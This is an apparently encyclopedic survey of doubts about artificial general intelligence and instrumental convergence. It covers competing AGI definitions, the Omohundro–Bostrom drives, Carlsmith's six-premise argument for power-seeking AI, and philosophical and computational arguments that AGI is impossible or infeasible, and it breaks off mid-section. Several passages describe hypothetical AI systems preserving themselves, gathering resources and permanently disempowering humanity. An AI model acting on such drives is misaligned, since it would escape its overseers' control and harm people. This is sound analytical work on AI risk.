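# Doubts about artificial general intelligence and about instrumental convergence: the positions, the arguments and the evidence

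## What artificial general intelligence and instrumental convergence mean

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a machine that can do most or all of the intellectual work that humans can do. Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with many different aims will tend to pursue the same means, such as survival, resources and control over their surroundings. One common argument that advanced AI could be catastrophic uses both ideas. The argument is that people will build machines that match or outdo humans, that some of these machines will have aims nobody intended, and that taking power from humans will help the machines achieve their aims, whatever those are. Some experts reject the first step because they think AGI is impossible or a very long way off. Others expect AGI within years but reject the step about power. People often confuse these two objections.

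### What counts as AGI

Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* traces the term to a small community of researchers who still wanted to build thinking machines in the 1990s, when most of their colleagues thought the idea absurd. The word "general" distinguished the machines they wanted to build from programs that did one thing, such as playing chess. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) describes AGI as a system that equals or exceeds human intelligence "in a wide variety of cognitive tasks". This definition doesn't specify how wide the variety must be, how well the system must perform, or which humans it should be compared with, and people have answered these questions in incompatible ways.

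OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, defines AGI in its charter as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". A system could meet this definition even if humans were still better at some paid work and at tasks nobody pays for.

Surveys of AI researchers often ask about a stricter milestone, "high-level machine intelligence", which is the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) reports a median expert estimate of 2047 for that milestone but 2116 for the "full automation of labor", which a casual reader would take for the same thing.

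A third approach defines AGI by the breadth of a machine's mental skills, without reference to the market. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) define it as an AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They take ten broad abilities from a standard psychological theory of human intelligence, including reasoning, working memory, vision and speed, and weight each at 10%. On this scale OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) scored 27% and its GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%. Both scored zero for long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning from new experience. The definition leaves out physical skills and specialised professional know-how. They call a machine that does almost all tasks better and more cheaply than people, including physical tasks, "Replacement AI".

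A system can pass one of these tests and fail another. Imagine software that does most paid work but cannot form lasting memories, so it rereads its own notes at the start of every task. It is AGI by OpenAI's charter. On the scale of mental skills it would score at most 90%, and Hendrycks and colleagues say that such a system would have a form of amnesia. It also isn't high-level machine intelligence if human workers can still do any task better or more cheaply. Now imagine a machine with every mental ability of a well-educated adult, but no hands and no specialist training. Hendrycks and colleagues would call it AGI, but it might outperform humans at very little paid work, because a well-educated adult is worse at surgery than a surgeon and worse at tax law than a tax lawyer.

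The same problem arises with real systems. After OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the company's president, Greg Brockman, said of AGI that "I do think we're there", and Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, said that AGI had arrived. According to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), neither man specified a definition or a test, and no generally accepted test exists. Astra is not AGI under the survey's wording, because a model without a body cannot do physical work such as bricklaying more cheaply than a human worker. Whether it is AGI under the charter's wording depends on evidence about paid work, which high scores in mathematics do not provide. The scores published by Hendrycks and colleagues are for models at least a year older than Astra.

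Musser observes that generality and level of ability are separate dimensions. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow. The first large language models (LLMs), neural networks that developers train to predict text, were barely articulate but could attempt almost anything. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google therefore holds that AGI arrived with them. Joscha Bach, another early champion of the term, denies that today's systems qualify, arguing that a truly intelligent machine would learn better than they do from far less text. One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* sets another standard, an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that a person can do on a computer. Its author, a professor of entrepreneurship, judged Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 to be "almost" AGI in that sense, after excluding physical work, dealings with other people and most whole jobs.

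Aguilera Briones made a more systematic comparison, using several families of definition to test the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim held only under definitions based on task performance. It failed under those based on a profile of human abilities or on how efficiently a system learns new skills, and it could not be judged under economic definitions without evidence that machines had replaced labour. Aguilera Briones did all the scoring alone, on sources from 2024 and 2025, so the individual verdicts carry limited weight and may be out of date. The finding that the verdict varies with the definition is harder to dismiss. Some critics go further and argue that general intelligence is not a coherent target, but the doubts that follow assume that it is one, at least roughly.

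### Four doubts about AGI

Someone who says that AGI is not coming may mean that it is impossible in principle, so that no machine could have general intelligence, whatever its design or computing power. Everitt and colleagues attribute classic arguments against human-like AI to Hubert Dreyfus, J. R. Lucas, Roger Penrose and John Searle. They say the philosopher David Chalmers replied to these arguments by appealing to the possibility of emulating a brain on a computer.

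A more modest claim is that AGI is possible in principle but infeasible in practice, like a map of every grain of sand on Earth. A critic can accept that a generally intelligent machine could exist but deny that any realistic amount of data, time and computation would let people find it.

Others object only to present methods. They think that LLMs will not become AGI, even with further training, but that some other design might. Still others see no barrier and accept that AGI will come, but think it is many decades away.

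If AGI is impossible, it is also infeasible, and if it is infeasible, present methods must fail. But the failure of present methods would not imply that AGI is far off, because new methods can come quickly. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, holds both that something important is missing and that the wait will be short. In April 2026 he listed continuous learning, memory and reliable reasoning among the problems that researchers still had to solve. That autumn he told an interviewer that he expected AGI in two to three years, as reported in Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026).

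The doubts also differ in what could refute them. One working AGI would refute both the claim that AGI is impossible and the claim that it is infeasible, but it would refute the doubt about present methods only if it was built with those methods. The belief that AGI is distant is the one most easily weakened by ordinary news. In December 2025, Hassabis was still saying that AGI was five to ten years away.

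### From goals to convergence

A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake. An instrumental goal is something an agent wants as a means to a final goal. One person might want to open a restaurant, another to sail round the world, and a third to put four children through university. Their final goals have almost nothing in common, but saving money and staying healthy would help all three. Money and health are therefore convergent instrumental goals for people, meaning that they help to achieve many different final goals.

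The computer scientist Steve Omohundro applied the idea to machines in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). He argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would show certain "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present unless the designers counteract them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the thesis its standard form in 2012. He argued that some instrumental values would raise an agent's chance of reaching its goal for a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them.

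Everitt and colleagues give the usual list of instrumental goals. An agent that improves itself gets better at reaching its goal. An agent that survives, and whose later versions keep the same goal, is more likely to see that goal achieved. More resources help with nearly any goal. Other writers add developing better technology. The list has exceptions, mostly where other agents are watching. For example, an agent might gain by rewriting its own goals so that it always honours contracts, since others would then be more willing to deal with it.

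Bostrom also defends the orthogonality thesis, which is that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. On this view, a very intelligent machine whose goal was to make paperclips or compute digits of pi would not decide that the goal was silly and pursue human happiness instead.

Orthogonality matters to the argument about risk because it leaves a capable machine's final goals open. If those goals can't be inferred from the machine's capability, predictions about its behaviour need another basis, which instrumental convergence is supposed to provide.

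How much the instrumental convergence thesis supports depends on which version is meant. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, points out that Bostrom's statement contains an inference, and separates it into distinct claims. Goal Realization is the claim that certain means would help to achieve a wide range of goals in a wide range of situations. Goal Pursuit is the claim that a wide range of intelligent agents would probably pursue those means. Catastrophic Goal Pursuit adds that they would pursue them far enough that success would permanently disempower humanity.

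Thorstad gives the example of money, which would help him with many of his goals. It does not follow that he would rob a bank if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Most people want a salary, but few would rob a bank for more money, and very few want to rule the world. An agent can recognise that something would be useful and not pursue it, or want only a moderate amount of it.

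Hardly anyone disputes Goal Realization. For power, it is close to true by definition, since writers on the subject commonly use "power" to mean whatever helps many kinds of agent pursue many kinds of objective. Most of the disputes concern the steps from there to Goal Pursuit and on to Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. Thorstad argues that the leading defences of the thesis do not establish those steps. His bank robber example does not settle the matter by itself. Most people don't rob banks because they have other values that weigh against the money, and it is disputed whether artificial agents will have such values and hold them firmly enough. The terminology also makes the gap between the claims easy to miss. Thorstad quotes several authors who define instrumental convergence as the weak claim about usefulness, so two people can both "accept instrumental convergence" and disagree about everything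 that bears on risk.

### The argument that joins them

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), a report written at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, gives the most detailed version of the argument for catastrophe. It concerns what Carlsmith calls APS systems, which have three properties. First, they have advanced capabilities, meaning that they outperform the best humans at some set of tasks that bring real power in today's world, such as scientific research, engineering, political or military strategy, hacking and persuasion. Second, they plan, using a model of the world to make and carry out plans towards objectives. Third, they have strategic awareness, meaning that their model includes the effects of gaining or keeping power over humans. AlphaGo, the program that beat human champions at the board game Go, plans in this sense but has no strategic awareness, because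 it models only the game.

The argument has six premises about the period up to 2070, and each assumes the ones before it. The names in the table are Thorstad's.

| Premise | What it claims | Doubts that bear on it |
|---|---|---|
| Possibility | People will be able to build APS systems, at a cost they can afford | AGI is impossible, infeasible, beyond any method found by 2070, or further off than that |
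| Incentives | People will have strong reasons to build and deploy them | Specialised tools that do not plan could do the work instead |
| Alignment Difficulty | Systems that never seek power in unintended ways will be much harder to build than systems that do so but still look attractive to deploy | Goal Realization does not lead to Goal Pursuit |
| Power-Seeking | Some deployed systems will seek power in unintended ways, with damage above a trillion dollars | Goal Realization does not lead to Goal Pursuit |
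| Disempowerment | This will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | Goal Pursuit does not lead to Catastrophic Goal Pursuit |
| Catastrophe | That loss will destroy humanity's long-term potential | Neither doubt; the objections are ethical |

In 2021 Carlsmith put the chance that all six premises hold at about 5%, and in 2022 he raised it to more than 10%. His original figure for Possibility was about 65%. Dividing 5% by 65% gives roughly 8% for the other five premises together, so on his 2021 numbers even a reader certain that APS systems were coming should have thought a catastrophe unlikely. Most of his doubt was about the later premises, where the argument relies on instrumental convergence.

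The table also shows why doubts about AGI and doubts about instrumental convergence are independent. Possibility requires capable agents, but Carlsmith says they need not be "AGI" or "human-level AI". They only need to be superior at some powerful tasks, and many smaller systems working together could achieve this. He also doesn't assume that an APS system can keep learning once it is in use, so a dangerous agent might lack long-term memory storage, the ability on which GPT-4 and GPT-5 scored zero. A critic could be right that machines will never have the full breadth of a human mind, and almost all of the argument would still apply.

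A machine could also have all ten of the abilities that Hendrycks and colleagues test and no inclination to gather power. They use a separate name, "Self-Sustaining AI", for a system that can acquire resources and defend its existence, and say that such a system could arrive before or after AGI. The engineer Eric Drexler, whose view Everitt and colleagues report, argues that AGI need not be an agent, because automated research tools could together become superhuman without any part of the system pursuing a long-term goal. Bostrom worries that the rewards for turning such tools into agents would be too great to resist. Both assume very capable machines and disagree about the incentives to make them agents.

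This separation has a limit, because the higher the bar for a dangerous system, the more a doubt about general intelligence counts against Possibility. Carlsmith admits that he set the bar for advanced capability low, and that some systems above it might not threaten anyone. He prefers the survey's threshold, which is machines that do roughly any task better and more cheaply than human workers. Somebody who thinks that no machine will ever beat the best humans at research, strategy or persuasion rejects Possibility wherever the bar is set, and need not discuss what goals such a machine would have.

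## The view that machines cannot have general intelligence

One well-known argument that no machine could match a human mind comes from mathematical logic. Other arguments draw on the philosophy of language, the study of bodily skill, the mathematics of complex systems, and biology. Some critics deny that a machine could understand anything, while others deny that it could behave intelligently across the full range of situations that people handle. This difference matters because the argument about catastrophe depends on what machines do.

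### Gödel's theorem

The Oxford philosopher J. R. Lucas published the logical argument in 1961, and the physicist Roger Penrose developed it in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). It relies on a theorem that Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 about formal systems, which are fixed sets of axioms and rules of proof that a computer could apply. A formal system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. For any consistent system strong enough to express ordinary arithmetic, Gödel showed how to construct a statement about numbers that the system cannot prove. In effect, the statement is "this system does not prove this statement", which is true because the system does not prove it.

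Lucas asks us to suppose that some machine is equivalent to a human mathematician. The statements that the machine can prove are the theorems of some formal system, and that system has a Gödel statement. If the machine is consistent, it can't prove this statement. The mathematician can follow Gödel's reasoning and see that it is true. She can therefore do something that the machine can't, so the two are not equivalent. The same reasoning applies to any other machine.

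The weak step is the claim that she can see the statement is true. Gödel's reasoning shows only that the statement is true if the system is consistent, and a machine can prove that conditional too. To conclude that the statement is true, the mathematician must also know that the system is consistent, and she has no way of knowing this about a system rich enough to reproduce everything she could ever prove. Gödel also proved that no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency. If she were such a machine, she could not prove her own consistency, and human mathematicians already seem to be in that position. Gottlob Frege, a founder of modern logic, spent years building a system for arithmetic that Bertrand Russell then showed to be inconsistent. The philosopher Hilary Putnam made this objection to arguments from Gödel's theorem in 1960, a year before Lucas's paper appeared.

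Lucas answered that sane people are consistent in the sense that matters, because they withdraw a claim when somebody shows them that it leads to a contradiction. But a machine could withdraw claims too, and neither the person nor the machine would have proof that no contradictions remained. Penrose applied the argument to the methods that mathematicians share instead of to individuals, and concluded that these methods aren't an algorithm that mathematicians could know to be sound. Mathematicians could still be using an algorithm whose soundness they can't verify, or one that sometimes makes mistakes.

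Even if Lucas were right, the gap between people and machines might be very small, since it would consist of statements specially constructed by logicians. A person who could not settle any of them could still run a company or design a weapon, and the argument gives no reason to think that a machine could not do the same work.

### The Chinese room

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), the philosopher John Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese, locked in a room with a rule book written in English. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. The man uses the rules to match the characters by their shapes and passes back other characters. His answers look like a native speaker's, but he understands none of the conversation. Searle argued that a computer running a program does the same thing, so running a program is not enough for understanding, however good the answers are.

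The standard reply to Searle's Chinese room argument is that the man in the room is only one part of the system. He does the work of a computer's processor, and nobody expects a processor to understand Chinese by itself. Any understanding belongs to the whole system of man, rules and stored information. Searle answered that if the man memorised the rule book and worked outdoors, he would be the whole system and still not understand Chinese. His critics replied that the man might then be running a second mind that had no access to his own. Philosophers still disagree about who is right.

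Searle argued against the idea that the right program is sufficient for a mind, but he did not think that machines as such are incapable of thought. Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, quotes him as saying that people's bodies and brains are machines.

Searle's Chinese room thought experiment assumes that the program behaves flawlessly, so it cannot show that a machine would fail at any task. The room could be AGI by the definition in OpenAI's charter. Carlsmith's argument requires systems that plan, but someone who thinks that planning requires real understanding can replace "plans" with "behaves as if it plans", and the danger is the same. A message from the room could persuade its reader even if nothing in the room understood it. Searle's conclusion matters more for moral questions, such as whether a future populated by machines would contain anyone whose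 life could go well.

In *There is no Artificial General Intelligence*, Landgrebe and Smith (2019) describe their position as one step beyond Searle's, because they deny that a computer could even sustain an open-ended conversation.

### Dreyfus on skill

Hubert Dreyfus attacked the assumption that intelligence consists of applying rules to facts, first in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), a report for the RAND Corporation, and then in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972). At the time, many AI researchers hoped to give machines common sense by writing down what people know. Dreyfus argued that skilled people mostly don't work from such knowledge. A host who notices a guest shivering and closes the window, for example, doesn't go through a list of facts about the room to find out that the shivering matters and the colour of her scarf does not. If he used a rule to pick out the relevant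 facts, he would need another rule to tell him when the first one applied, and so on without end. Dreyfus thought people avoid this regress because they have bodies and needs and have grown up among other people, so they already see a situation as calling for some response. He thought a computer could not avoid it, because it has none of these things and depends on rules alone.

AI researchers call a version of this difficulty the frame problem: how to specify what is relevant in a given situation. In *How Organisms Come to Know the World* (2022), Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman still counted it among the major obstacles to AGI.

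Machine learning undermined the premise that a computer can only use rules somebody has written down. A network that recognises faces learns from photographs, and nobody tells it what makes a face. It still follows instructions, but these are for multiplying and adding numbers, whereas Dreyfus's regress concerns rules that describe things such as eyes and noses. Dreyfus recognised this difference, and in the 1992 edition of his book he treated neural networks as a more promising approach. But he predicted that a network would not generalise as people do unless it shared their needs and had a body like theirs.

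That prediction is much easier to test than his original argument. An LLM has no body, but it learns from an enormous amount of text by people who have one, and their sense of what matters affects what they write. How much of that sense a machine can pick up from text is an empirical question, and the answer may be different for conversation than for plumbing.

### Landgrebe and Smith on complex systems

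The most developed argument that AGI is impossible is in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022, second edition 2025) by Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith, who defended it against its critics in October 2026. They are materialists who think that the obstacle is mathematical. Their argument doesn't rely on consciousness, as Searle's does, or on exotic physics, as Penrose's does.

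*Why machines will still not rule the world* (Landgrebe and Smith, 2026) argues that a computer can reproduce a system's behaviour only if someone can obtain an adequate model of the system, because computers run algorithms and algorithms implement mathematical models. It holds that human intelligence is the product of a complex system, the human organism in its natural and social environment. As Landgrebe and Smith use the term, a complex system evolves, never settles into equilibrium, behaves differently in different contexts, and has no stable set of possible states. They argue that mathematics can model such systems only partially, approximately and for limited purposes.

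They add that a partial model isn't enough, because intelligence requires the whole system to function. Their evidence is that neurological diseases and psychoactive drugs impair thought by disturbing only part of how the brain works. They conclude that no computer will ever be generally intelligent, however fast it is.

The formal core of the argument is the claim that complex systems are non-ergodic. A quantity that changes by chance, such as a gambler's wealth, can be averaged over a very long time for one gambler or across a great many gamblers at once. A process is ergodic with respect to a quantity if the two averages agree. In symbols, (1/T)∫₀ᵀ X(t) dt approaches E[X] as T grows, where X is the quantity, the first expression is its average along one history, and E[X] is its average across all possible histories.

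Landgrebe and Smith borrow an example from the physicist Ole Peters in which the average across many players differs from one player's average over time. Each round of a gamble multiplies a player's wealth by either 1.5 or 0.6, with equal probability. Across many players, wealth grows on average by a factor of ½ × 1.5 + ½ × 0.6 = 1.05 per round, a gain of 5%. But someone who keeps playing wins about half the time, and one win and one loss together multiply wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9. That is a factor of √0.9, or about 0.949, per round, a loss of about 5%. If everyone starts with $100, then after 100 rounds the players' average wealth is about $13,000, but the typical player has about 52 cents. Only about one player in a hundred does as well as the average, so a forecast based on the average would be badly wrong for nearly everyone.

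Machine learning also relies on averages. In supervised learning, developers adjust a model f to reduce its average error on n examples, (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ), where ℓ measures how far the model's answer f(xᵢ) is from the right answer yᵢ. They use this average to estimate the error to expect on new cases. The estimate is reliable only if the new cases come from the same probability distribution as the examples. In their earlier paper, Landgrebe and Smith illustrate the method with a spam filter, which learns from emails that people have already sorted. If spammers change their methods, the filter's error on the old emails is no longer a reliable estimate of its error on new ones. Landgrebe and Smith hold that because people and their environment are non-ergodic, the future never comes from the same distribution as the past, so no sample of past behaviour is adequate.

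This step is weaker than it looks, because Peters's gamble is non-ergodic and yet two multipliers and a coin describe it completely. A program could infer them from a few dozen rounds. Landgrebe and Smith reply that the example does not generalise to real complex systems, which lack its regularity. Their case then depends on the claim that human life has too few stable patterns to learn from, which ergodic theory does not establish.

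The lack of a guarantee also doesn't mean that a machine will fail. A child who has learned to add two-digit numbers can add six-digit numbers, which come from a different distribution, because the rule she learned holds for both. Researchers have to test machines to find out whether they learn rules that carry over in this way.

### The appeals to neural networks and to physics

Defenders of AGI have two theoretical replies to Landgrebe and Smith. One uses the universal approximation theorems, published in 1989 by George Cybenko and, separately, by Kurt Hornik and colleagues. They proved that a neural network with a single layer of units between its input and output can approximate any continuous function as closely as one likes, if the layer is large enough and the inputs stay within a bounded range. If intelligent behaviour is a function from a person's perceptions to their actions, some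 network can approximate it.

Landgrebe and Smith answer that the theorems establish only that such a network exists, not that training on finite data would find it. The theorems also assume a fixed function on a bounded range of inputs, whereas living things deal with open and shifting situations, and there may be no stable function to approximate.

They are right that a network's existence does not imply that anyone can find it, and a separate proof in learning theory is meant to show that nobody could. Their point about stability is less convincing. If a person reacts differently to the same joke on Monday and on Friday, the same function can still describe both reactions, provided its input includes everything that happened in between. People also have finite lives and senses of finite precision, so the range of their inputs is vast but bounded.

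The other reply appeals to physics. Its most ambitious version goes beyond David Chalmers's point about brain emulation and uses a principle that the physicist David Deutsch proposed in 1985, now usually called the Church-Turing-Deutsch principle. According to this principle, a universal computer can perfectly simulate every finite physical system. Deutsch's universal computer was a quantum computer, because an ordinary one can't perfectly simulate quantum systems. The brain is a finite physical system, so a universal quantum computer could simulate it to any desired precision. If the simulation did whatever the brain would do, it would be as intelligent as the brain's owner.

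Landgrebe and Smith object that Deutsch's principle is a conjecture, and that modern physics gives accurate models only of artificial or highly idealised situations. They add that simulating a brain would require specifying the state of roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles, the laws governing their interactions, and the environment with which the brain constantly exchanges energy and information. They also say that even a perfect simulation would only reproduce one trajectory of a non-ergodic system, and would not be a model that predicts an open environment.

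The last objection fails because a human brain is not a model that predicts an open environment either. It follows one trajectory, forms some expectations, and is often surprised. A simulation that did the same would have the ability in dispute.

The demand for exact information is also too strict. A cup of coffee or a night's sleep changes the state of an enormous number of particles in a person's brain, but the person still has general intelligence. A simulation with slightly wrong starting conditions might be a slightly different person, which would be enough for general intelligence.

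A serious practical difficulty remains, because nobody can measure a brain in anything like the required detail. Landgrebe and Smith think that nobody can obtain a model of such a complex system, but they say explicitly that they don't think the system's dynamics would be uncomputable once known. Their position is therefore closer to the claim that AGI is infeasible than to the claim that it is impossible in principle, even though they insist that "no machine will ever achieve" it. The physical argument is a good reply to someone who thinks a thinking computer is inconceivable, but it doesn't help anyone build one.

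### Whether a machine needs a full model

Rapaport, a computer scientist and philosopher at Smith's own university, examined the argument of the 2022 book premise by premise. He found that it confuses two meanings of "cannot": that no known mathematics can model complex systems, and that no possible mathematics could. Landgrebe and Smith claim the latter, but their evidence supports only the former. As an example of mathematical impossibility, they mention the halting problem. Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Rapaport observes that they have no comparable proof about minds. They cite the opinions of Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg to rule out a mathematical revolution, and he replies that nobody before Newton and Leibniz could have foreseen calculus. He also notes that a textbook they rely on describes complex systems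 as algorithmic.

Rapaport raises a second objection, which does not depend on future mathematics. He denies that building a general intelligence requires emulating the brain. He distinguishes producing the same results as a person from producing them in the same way, and thinks most AI researchers aim only at the same results. He quotes the computer scientist Edward Fredkin: "We still don't understand feathers, but we can fly." The evidence from disease and drugs does not answer this objection. It shows that damage to a brain can damage thought, just as a damaged wing can ground a bird, but it does not show whether anything else could think.

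Landgrebe and Smith write in the book that for an AGI in natural environments "inexact predictions are insufficient". Rapaport asks why, since people manage with inexact predictions all the time. Human drivers have accidents, and a self-driving car would be an improvement if it had fewer. Engineers decide how much accuracy a job requires and look for a model that provides it, without tracking every molecule of water in a pipe. Rapaport also suggests that a useful model has to leave things out, since a mind that attended to everything would be too overwhelmed to act. He adds in passing that a machine that couldn't understand a pun might still rule the world.

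Landgrebe and Smith's account of people raises a further difficulty. In their 2026 paper they write that the human brain can respond adequately to non-ergodic processes "without any preparation", and that this ability is intelligence. But a brain is a physical system with a finite number of cells and a few decades of experience. Like a machine, it faces a shifting world and can learn only from the past. Evolution prepared it in part, but evolution also worked from past environments. If a finite sample of a non-ergodic world were never enough to learn from, people would fail as well.

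The best answer available to Landgrebe and Smith is that a brain doesn't need a model of itself, because it already is the system, while an engineer who wants to build an equivalent has to get a model from somewhere. This is a real difference, but nobody had to understand language to train a network on it. Training produced a model that its designers could not have written down. Landgrebe and Smith accept this, and describe LLMs as huge implicit models that capture some things well, such as most of syntax. They maintain that such models can't cope with situations absent from their training data. They also dispute the benchmark scores that seem to show otherwise, and predict that the models will fail tests built from constantly renewed, unfamiliar material. That prediction could turn out to be false, and a mathematical proof of impossibility would not depend on how such experiments turn out.

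### Organisms and their own goals

Roli and colleagues base their objection on biology. They say general intelligence includes reasoning, learning and problem-solving, as well as dealing with ambiguity and "autonomously defining and adjusting goals". They argue that all of these abilities involve noticing affordances, the opportunities and obstacles that an environment presents to an agent with goals. For someone who wants to get upstairs, a step is an opportunity to climb.

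Their main example is an engine block. It is made to propel a car, but it can also serve as the chassis of a tractor or as a paperweight, its cylinders can hold wine bottles, and its corners can crack coconuts. Nobody can list all its uses in advance, and someone who knows that it can hold down paper can't deduce from this that it can crack coconuts. They say an algorithm works by deduction within a fixed set of categories that its designers or training data supply. It can recombine what is in that set, as a child recombines Lego bricks, but it can't find a property that was not already there.

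They then imagine a robot that has to open a coconut with only the engine block. It might discover by moving about at random that the block is hard and sharp, but it would not know that this fact was useful and that "the block moves left when pushed" was not. If the solution took several steps, the early ones would bring no visible progress, so the robot would have nothing to optimise and would depend on luck.

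On this account, organisms can do better because things matter to them. A living cell's metabolism produces its proteins and membranes, and the membranes control what enters and leaves, which maintains the conditions the metabolism needs. Biologists call this self-production autopoiesis. The cell exists only as long as this process continues, so staying alive is a goal that nobody gave it. Food is good for the cell and poison is bad for it, and even a bacterium can swim towards food and away from poison. A program has nothing at stake, so nothing is relevant to it unless a designer has made it so.

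Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, extends the argument. He points out that a program can be stored, erased and reloaded without harm, while an organism must work constantly to persist. Engineers keep software separate from hardware, whereas in a cell the genes code for the enzymes that read the genes. He also says that an algorithm works in a "small world", where every problem is already well defined, while an organism lives in a "large world", where information is scarce and misleading and it must first work out what the problem is. According to the notes to Brain Inspired's *BI 241 Johannes Jaeger* (2026), in July 2026 he still presented the ability to judge what is relevant as a fundamental difference between organisms and AI.

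Even if the uses of an object cannot all be listed, it is doubtful that this limits what algorithms can do. A finite grammar can generate sentences that nobody has listed, and a program with a store of general facts can derive unlisted uses in the same way. Roli and colleagues concede that a program could work out how to crack a coconut with an engine block if it knew that the block had hard, sharp corners, that hitting a breakable thing against such corners breaks it, and that coconuts are breakable. None of these is a fact about the uses of engine blocks. A person who cracks a coconut this way presumably relies on similar knowledge.

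Robots also do not need to start with a designer's list of categories. *World Models and Predictive Coding for Cognitive and Developmental Robotics* (2023), a review, describes systems that learn affordances from raw sensory data by building a model of how their actions will change the world. It also identifies extracting meaningful objects and categories from such data as a difficult part of the work, so the review is evidence that a method exists but not that it has succeeded.

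Roli and colleagues anticipate the objection that learning systems discover patterns for themselves, and reply that designers still choose what the system measures and what counts as improvement. That is true, but it doesn't show that the resulting abilities are narrow. Natural selection favoured only what helped organisms leave descendants, yet it produced animals that can do mathematics. Roli and colleagues also claim that an AI system's outputs depend entirely on its inputs and not on its own internal history. In *Thoughts on paper How Organisms Come to Know the World*, a discussion on the web forum LessWrong, a commenter objected that an LLM's trained weights and long context amount to such a history. The objection holds against the claim as worded, but Roli and colleagues had in mind a system that builds and maintains itself, which stored weights do not do.

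Their conclusion also depends partly on how they define general intelligence. If it includes setting one's own goals, and only living things have goals of their own, then no computer program is generally intelligent. A machine could still outperform people at most paid work, or match an educated adult on all ten abilities that Hendrycks and colleagues test.

Jaeger answers the physical-simulation reply by arguing that most physical processes are not computations, even though computers can simulate them. The distinction matters for some processes, since a simulated storm does not get anyone wet. But Rapaport points out that simulating an information process can produce the real thing, as when a simulated mathematician proves a theorem.

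### What follows for machine drives

Unlike most arguments against AGI, this one also counts against instrumental convergence if it is sound. Roli and colleagues write that "No machine will want to replace us, since no machine will want anything". An agent with no final goals has no reason to seek survival or resources as means to them. And if machines can't discover new ways of using things, they will be bad at the improvisation needed to take power from humans.

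How far this argument counts against instrumental convergence depends on which part of it is true. Jaeger accepts that algorithms can outperform people at well-defined tasks and can have purposes that come from outside. Instrumental convergence requires only a purpose of that kind. On his account, an organism's other goals grow out of staying alive, whereas Omohundro and Bostrom describe machines that start with some other goal and preserve themselves in order to achieve it. A chess program has no stake in its queen's survival, but it protects the queen because losing it makes winning less likely. A machine that lacks wants in the biological sense could still protect itself in this way. To rule that out, Roli and colleagues need their stronger claim that algorithms cannot find new means to an end in an open world, which has the weakest support.

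They limit the impossibility to algorithms that an ordinary computer could run, rather than extending it to every artificial system. Jaeger predicts that if AGI ever arrives, it will come out of a biological laboratory. Roli and colleagues say they are both curious and apprehensive about robots built from living cells. Such a machine could choose its own goals, and they expect that it would not share human interests and that people might be unable to control it.

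## The view that general intelligence cannot feasibly be learned from data

The universal approximation theorems guarantee that a suitable neural network exists, but they give no way to find it. Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, claim to have proved that no feasible method could find one by learning from examples of human behaviour. Unlike Landgrebe and Smith, they grant that human thinking is a form of computation, so a program with human intelligence could exist. But they claim that finding it would take an astronomical amount of time.

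Iris van Rooij and her co-authors aim the argument at AI companies that present AGI as inevitable and near. ScienceBlog's *Team claims human-level AI is impossible* quotes van Rooij, the lead author, as calling AGI with human-level cognition "impossible". In the paper, they call it infeasible, like making a map of every grain of sand.

### Intractable problems

Computer scientists judge how hard a problem is by how fast the work grows with the size of the input, n. Comparing every pair of names on a list of n names takes about n² steps. Trying every setting of n on/off switches takes 2ⁿ steps. When n is 100, that is 10,000 steps for the names and about 1.27 × 10³⁰ for the switches. A computer that performs a billion steps per second would compare the names in a hundred-thousandth of a second, but it would take about 40 trillion years to try every switch setting. A computer twice as fast could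 handle only one more switch in the same time.

A method runs in polynomial time if the number of steps grows no faster than nᶜ, where n is the size of the input and c is fixed. A problem is tractable if some polynomial-time method solves every case of it, and intractable otherwise. To argue that a problem is intractable, theorists usually show that it is NP-hard. NP is the class of problems, such as sudoku, whose solutions are quick to check, and a fast method for any NP-hard problem would give a fast method for everything in NP. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists, but nobody has proved this conjecture, which is written P ≠ NP.

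An NP-hard problem can have many easy cases. For example, scheduling exams in a fixed number of time slots so that no student has two at once is NP-hard in general, but it is trivial at a college where every student takes only one course.

### The learning problem

Van Rooij and colleagues imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who wants to build a human-like AI by machine learning. A string of n bits describes each situation s, and a shorter or longer string describes each behaviour b. In any situation, people might display some set of behaviours Bₛ out of the set B of all possible behaviours. Ingenia can draw as many examples (s, b) as she likes from a distribution D, and has room for a program of at most K bits. She must find a program A within that limit such that

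Pr[A(s) ∈ Bₛ] ≥ |Bₛ|/|B| + ε(n).

The left side is the probability that the program does something a person might do. The fraction on the right is the success rate of random guessing, and ε(n) is a small margin above it. If a person might give any of 8 responses out of 1,000 possible ones, guessing succeeds 0.8% of the time, and a program that succeeded 0.9% of the time might be good enough. The margin can shrink as situations become more complex, but no faster than 1/nᵈ for some fixed d. Ingenia needs only a probability δ(n) of finding such a program, which can be small in the same way.

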